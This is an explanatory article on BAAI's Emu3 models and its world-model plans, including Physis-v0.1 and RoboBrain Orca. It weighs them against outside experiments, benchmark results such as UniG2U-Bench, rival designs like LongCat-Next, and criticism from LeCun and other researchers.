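Emu3.5 falls somewhere between the first two classes of model. The best evidence that Emu3's approach can help robots comes from UniVLA, a robot model built on Emu3, which belongs to the first class. Wang calls that class "the present" and world models "the future".

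BAAI's fifth route combines the language-centred and representation-centred routes. The model would compress text, images, actions and other data into one latent space, and separate decoders would turn its predictions into words, pictures or movements. A robot that predicts a cup will tip over could use the same prediction to describe the spill, generate an image of it, or catch the cup. Wang keeps language in the design because he thinks it carries much of what people know about the physical world.

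He told 钛媒体 that this continues Emu3.5's training idea, in which the model learns from all kinds of data together in one shared space. The shared training does continue, but where Emu3.5 predicts the tokens of a picture, the new approach is meant to predict a physical state that can be decoded into a picture if needed.

Wang criticizes JEPA on the grounds that changes in a visual representation are not the same as changes governed by physical law. BAAI's latent space could have the same weakness unless its training ties it to physical quantities. He admits that the route is unproven and has not yet formally included it in his classification. He said in 界面新闻 that the bet on latent space might be right or wrong, and that the results would show in a couple of years.

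### Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca

BAAI presented two models built on the new definition in June 2026. It describes one of them, Physis-v0.1, as the world's first general world foundation model, according to CGTN (2026). An encoder converts video, depth images, three-dimensional point clouds, and force and touch readings into a common set of latent physical states, and the model predicts how these change. The model can reason over long periods in more than 50 complex physical scenarios, according to 证券时报's *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态” 智源研究院发布全球首个通用世界基座模型*.

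At a press briefing, Wang showed examples of realistic refraction and of a clock that displayed the right time after leaving the picture and returning. These closely match his requirements, but BAAI chose them. 证券时报 gives no parameter count, training data size or test score, and BAAI does not seem to have published a technical report on Physis. Wang called the model very early, which is why its version number is 0.1.

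RoboBrain Orca applies the idea to robots. It uses a single representation of the scene to reason in words, predict what the robot will see and decide how to move. Its training included large amounts of first-person interaction data. BAAI intends it to work unsupervised for long periods in warehouses and hotels.

In December, 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026) credited Physis to Inverse Matrix, a start-up that Chen Boyuan co-founded, and said the company had launched it at BAAI's conference. In June, Wang had introduced Chen, then 22, as the head of a world-model centre at BAAI. Physis may well be a joint effort, but the reports don't explain how the work was divided.

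The same article describes BAAI's review of 102 public benchmarks in robotics, world models, autonomous driving and related fields. The institute found them fragmented and complained that some of their creators also competed on them. BAAI did the same with Emu3.5, which it evaluated on exploration and manipulation tests of its own design. On 24 November it released REAL, its own evaluation system for physical AI, with four leaderboards.

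Wang compares world models today to deep learning in about 2012, when neural networks could solve particular tasks but ChatGPT was still ten years away. He thinks three to five years may be enough this time, mainly because he expects gathering the data to take that long. Video is the easiest data to collect in bulk, but he told 邱 that researchers have not yet made full use of the physical information in it. He thinks simulated data is needed to help make up for the shortage of real data, but doubts developers can rely on it entirely, because it may not be accurate enough. He expects broader influence to take longer, and told the *Beijing Daily* that world foundation models could become a major disruptive technology within five to ten years.

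For Wang, the most direct test is to put the model on a real robot and see whether it can complete tasks that were not in its training data and make sensible decisions in complicated settings. In one of his examples, a robot in a home or hotel sees a hand gesture and must infer from the situation which door to close. Attractive pictures would help a model much less in this test than in ChatGPT's comparisons. Success would not by itself show that prediction was responsible, since a robot can also succeed through well-practised movements. To find out, researchers would have to test the same robot with and without the training in prediction, as the UniVLA team did in simulation.

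## Outside experiments, reception and criticism

The UniVLA experiments covered simulated robot arms. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and New York University, studied a similar question more broadly in *Beyond Language Modeling* and found that training on ordinary video makes a model better at predicting the results of actions. Their model doesn't generate images the way Emu3 does, however, so the result supports Wang's case for training on everything together, but not his case for using next-token prediction for everything.

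### Joint training from scratch

Most unified models start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the joint training added. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch. Their standard model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for any one token. It learns text by next-token prediction, as Emu3 does, but learns images and video by flow matching, the relative of diffusion that EMMA also uses. The training software mixes the numbers that represent a picture, z₀, with random noise, ε:

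zₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean picture at t = 1. The model receives the mixture and estimates z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. The loss is the squared error of that estimate. Generating a frame takes 25 steps in the estimated direction.

The team first checked whether visual data interferes with language. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about as much visual data. Adding raw video slightly improved the model's predictions of held-out web text and slightly worsened its predictions of a less familiar collection of notes. Captioned images did more harm than video, which the team attributes to the wording of the captions.

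They also compared a joint model with single-purpose models at the same computing budget, which the 2024 Emu3 paper had not done. At 10²¹ operations, the joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) On DPG-Bench, the joint model scored 0.622, compared with 0.598 for a model trained only to generate images from text. The differences are small, but joint training did not worsen either result.

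The results are less encouraging for Wang's argument that a simple design is easier to scale. Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, as the computing budget C grows, the best amount of text grows as C^0.53 and the best amount of visual data as C^0.63. Larger models therefore need more visual data relative to text. The best ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and 51 times as high for one with 1 trillion. A single dense transformer, like Emu3's, cannot be trained on the best amount of both.

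A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, halved the difference between the exponents, to 0.05. The exponents might differ for a model that predicts discrete image tokens, but they give some reason to doubt that the simplest design scales best.

### Learning to navigate from ordinary video

For the world-model experiment, the team used recordings from mobile robots. The model receives four frames and a movement, written as numbers for distance and turning angle, and predicts the next view. To plan a route, the software generates 120 two-second sequences of movements. The model predicts where each one leads, and the software averages the five whose last frames look most like a picture of the goal. The team then measured how far the planned path was from the real robot's path.

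Doubling the navigation data from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens improved the plans moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead of more navigation data improved them more. Text and captioned images helped too, but less than video. In a second experiment, the team fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance levelled off once that share reached 1%, or 2 billion tokens.

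The model seems to have learned most of what it needed from data with no record of a robot's movements. This is encouraging for Wang's approach, because video is plentiful and robot data is scarce. The experiment also suggests a remedy for a weakness of Emu3.5, whose training data describes actions only in words. Tong and colleagues wrote exact movements as ordinary text and didn't have to change the model's architecture.

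But navigation is a narrow test. The camera moves for two seconds through a scene where little else happens, so a correct prediction mostly requires getting the visual perspective right. A model could plan these routes perfectly and still fail to predict what happens in Wang's example of a bottle falling with or without a cap.

The study also did not test discrete image tokens. It compared three ways of representing a picture: a compressed version from which the picture can be reconstructed (a variational autoencoder, or VAE), features from a network that recognises what the picture contains (a semantic encoder), and raw pixels. It therefore can't show whether flow matching is better or worse than Emu3's objective.

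In outside experiments, semantic features worked better than VAEs for both answering questions and generating images. They scored three to four times as high on WISE, which tests whether generated images reflect factual knowledge. Emu3's tokenizer is more like a VAE because it was built to reproduce pictures. Some of Emu3's weaknesses may therefore come from what its tokens represent rather than from the decision to predict tokens.

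### Emu3 on an outside benchmark

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ability to generate images helps a model answer questions about images. The team, from Microsoft Research Asia and four universities, collected 3,000 questions and compared 21 unified models, including Emu3, with models that only answer questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Emu3, the LLaVA model they paired with it, and two newer unified models.

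| Type of question (number) | Emu3 | LLaVA | Show-o2 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (200) | 20.5 | 29.5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Geometry (200) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| Spatial reasoning (500) | 23.2 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 28.4 |
| Puzzles and games (537) | 13.4 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 23.8 |
| Perception (1,263) | 24.8 | 33.6 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Real-world applications (200) | 16.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
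| Charts (100) | 67.0 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 92.0 |
| Overall | 21.5 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |

Only three of the other 20 unified models scored lower overall than Emu3. Emu3 clearly led LLaVA only on charts, as in BAAI's own tests. The chart questions come from ChartQA, and Emu3's training data included images from a related training set.

In physics, Emu3 answered 41 of the 200 questions correctly and LLaVA got 59 right. The questions are mechanics and optics problems with diagrams, so they test taught knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to predict how a scene will continue. A low score is a bad sign for a supposed world model, but Emu3 may still have learned something about motion from video.

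The overall gap of 4.6 points doesn't measure how much adding image generation lowers performance either, because Emu3's transformer was not built on an earlier question-answering model. Wen and colleagues instead compared it with the closest substitute they could find. Their exact figures also need some caution because the paper contains errors. It lists Emu3 as a diffusion model that handles images and audio, and it gives two unrelated models, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, identical scores in every category. The study did not include Emu3.5.

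### Does generating images help a model understand them?

Unified models that did have a true predecessor usually scored lower than it. MammothModa2, for example, scored 30.0, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built on, scored 37.8. Wen and colleagues conclude that the two objectives interfere with each other. They reject the loss of earlier skills as an explanation because developers had kept training the models on question-answering data. This argument isn't conclusive, since the later data may have been worse than the original.

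There were exceptions, mainly in spatial reasoning and visual illusions. The team also had some models draw an intermediate picture before answering. Most did worse overall, but BAGEL's accuracy rose from 2% to 28% on mazes and from 1% to 20% on sliding puzzles. Both tasks require tracking a state that changes step by step, which is closer to what a world model does than reading a chart is. The team left Emu3 out of this test because it had not been trained to edit images.

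Tong and colleagues found a clearer benefit. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. The model could learn from the unlabelled video only by generating frames, so the result is fairly direct evidence that generation can help understanding. In their mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks most active in generating images were also the most active in interpreting them.

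The two studies may disagree because their models were trained in a different order. Tong and colleagues mixed text and visual data from the start, while most of the models in the benchmark were built by adding image generation to a finished model. If so, that favours training from scratch, as Emu3 did, over starting from Qwen3, as Emu3.5 did, but neither study tested this.

Other researchers also treat the question as open. *What Generation Knows* (2026) describes using understanding to improve generation as relatively mature, and using generation to improve understanding as less studied. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark that combines the two abilities in multi-turn tasks, found that being good at one did not guarantee good results on tasks that required both.

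### What other developers chose

The strongest outside support for Emu3's objective comes from Meituan, the delivery company where Wang once worked. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model that turns text, images and audio into discrete tokens and learns all of them by next-token prediction. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time.

LongCat-Next's developers acknowledge "widespread doubt" that discrete image tokens can work well for both understanding and generation, because a fixed codebook loses too much detail. Emu3 uses one codebook entry per patch, while LongCat-Next starts from semantic features and describes each patch with several entries in turn. The first entry is the closest match, the second approximates the error left by the first, and so on. Two levels of 1,000 entries each can represent a million combinations. The model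 adds a patch's codes together when reading it and produces them all in one step of the main network, so the sequence doesn't get longer.

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-Next interpreted images better than a Qwen3-VL model with a similar number of active parameters, and was competitive with Flux-dev, a specialised image generator. This suggests that Emu3's low scores on understanding did not have to result from its use of discrete tokens. But LongCat-Next was built on an existing language model, and Meituan presents it as a system for "seeing, painting, and talking", not as a world model.

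Show-o2 combines next-token prediction for text with flow matching for images and video. It scored ten points higher than Emu3 in the outside benchmark, and its physics score was almost double Emu3's. Like EMMA, though, it had the advantage of starting from a Qwen language model. Wen and colleagues found that unified models built on the same base model tended to gain and lose on the same types of question, while models that shared only a method of generating images were much less alike. For understanding, the starting model may matter more than the choice between tokens and diffusion.

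Some developers have also moved away from using the same weights for every kind of data. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate weights in part of each layer, perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and image scores rose slightly. Zhu Jun's group at Tsinghua University gives each kind of data its own weights and uses shared attention to exchange information between them. The group wants to keep plentiful video from overwhelming scarce robot data, according to the technology outlet 机器之心 in *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026).

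### LeCun's objection and Wang's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the four senior authors of *Beyond Language Modeling*. The paper calls text "a lossy compression of reality" and says that language models miss the physics, geometry and causality of the physical world. This objection applies less to Emu3, which learns from images and video as well as text.

LeCun's other objection is harder to answer in Emu3's case. According to 机器之心's summary, he wants models to learn the predictable structure of the world in an abstract latent space, keeping only what is useful for understanding, reasoning and planning. When a glass of water falls, anyone can predict that the carpet will get wet, even though nobody can predict the shape of every splash. Emu3 has to predict a token for every patch of the picture, including the splashes.

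The Meta and New York University results partly fit this view. The standard model predicts semantic features of the next frame, and a separate decoder turns them into pixels. Those features beat VAEs, but raw pixels came fairly close to them in question answering, so the evidence against predicting visible detail isn't decisive. The researchers also expect the boundary between multimodal models and world models to blur, much as Wang did in his 2024 roadmap.

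Wang told Qiu that he agrees with LeCun about the limits of large language models, but that giving up language would mean giving up the physical common sense people have accumulated. He gave the example of someone knocking over half a cup of water, where people can foresee which way the water will run and how the floor's material will affect its speed. He thinks a model needs to combine vision with reasoning in language to do the same.

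The example is not strong, since a cat can avoid a spill without any language. Wang's point works better for facts that are hard to see, such as which liquids are flammable or how much weight a shelf can hold. The navigation experiment partly supports him, because adding text improved the plans, although adding video improved them more. He and LeCun also disagree less than their exchange suggests. LeCun co-signed a paper on training models with language and vision together, and Wang's newer approach predicts latent states, so he in effect concedes much of the objection to predicting tokens or pixels.

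### Doubts about learning physics from video

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese researchers raised doubts about world models in general. None of those quoted in *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* (韦, 2026) mentioned Emu, but their criticisms apply to any model that learns physics mainly from video.

Zhang Lihua, a Fudan University professor who helped found the PhysX physics engine, said today's leading world models are still mostly data-driven visual models. He said training on a lot of video gives them something like human physical intuition, which often gets the general trend right but cannot guarantee a correct answer. In his view, exposure to many events does not amount to understanding the mechanism behind them.

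Zhang Lihua's company sells an alternative that combines an explicit physics simulator with a generative model that draws the result. Simulators can also be wrong, although explicit equations make the errors easier to find. Zhang's university team once trained robots that performed perfectly in a commercial simulator but failed in reality, and eventually discovered that the simulator's physics engine did not conserve momentum.

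Xu Huazhe, who founded a robotics company, said that everything a world model generates carries the model's quirks, so a robot that learns inside it may adapt to them instead of to the real world. If the model lets cups slide a little too easily, for example, the robot will learn to push too gently. Better-looking predictions might not solve this problem. Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University pointed to errors in predicting ahead and to the high cost of learning by trial and error.

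Zhu Jun views video more favourably, as the first stage towards a world model. 机器之心 illustrates his five levels with a glass pushed to the edge of a table. A first-level model generates video of the fall. At the second level, the user can change the viewpoint or the direction of the push and the scene responds. A third-level model judges whether a robot can catch the glass and produces the movement. A fourth-level system detects the danger unprompted and learns from failure, and a fifth-level system coordinates several agents.

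Zhu thinks existing systems have made some progress on the first three levels. On this scale, Emu3's video is at the first level, and Emu3.5's exploration task attempts the second. To go further, a model needs data on the actions, forces and intentions behind the changes shown in a video, and ordinary video rarely contains that data.

### How Emu3 was received

In an early reaction, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 386* that there "isn't any particular magic to Emu3" and found it notable for combining a simple approach with "outputs of compelling quality". He expected developers to add other kinds of data, such as audio, radar and 3D, to models of this type. LongCat-Next has since done this with audio.

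Press coverage has also credited Clark with saying that Emu3's focus on tokens unlocks great potential for scaling, but in the newsletter Clark was quoting BAAI's paper. Clark's own remarks are a favourable first impression, and the newsletter reports no tests of the model.

Publication in *Nature* is a more formal endorsement of Emu3, because the paper passed the journal's editors and reviewers, but it doesn't extend to Wang's later plans for world models. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, said in an interview in Geopolitechs that he submitted the work to *Nature* partly to "correct the biases of traditional natural science". He thinks scientists are too reluctant to accept a technology before they can explain it, and points out that aeroplanes flew before aerodynamics was mature.

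Huang's claims are also bolder than Wang's. He says the path to general intelligence has been found, and that general intelligence already exists to some extent if it means the ability to do a wide variety of tasks. He cites Emu3.5 in arguing that this path can extend to the physical world. He says the model began to understand and predict physical dynamics as parameters, data and computing increased, but BAAI's published results don't isolate such an effect.

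Huang also argues that diffusion is good at realistic pictures but doesn't focus on the relationships between the objects in them. The navigation results are evidence against too sharp a distinction, since a model that generates images by flow matching learned to predict how a view changes with movement.

When the interviewer asked what a true world model still lacks, Huang said data. He said that current training largely leaves out properties such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass, which someone who runs into it needs to know. He wants to add data from scientific experiments and molecular measurements because he doesn't think the language and images on the internet are enough.
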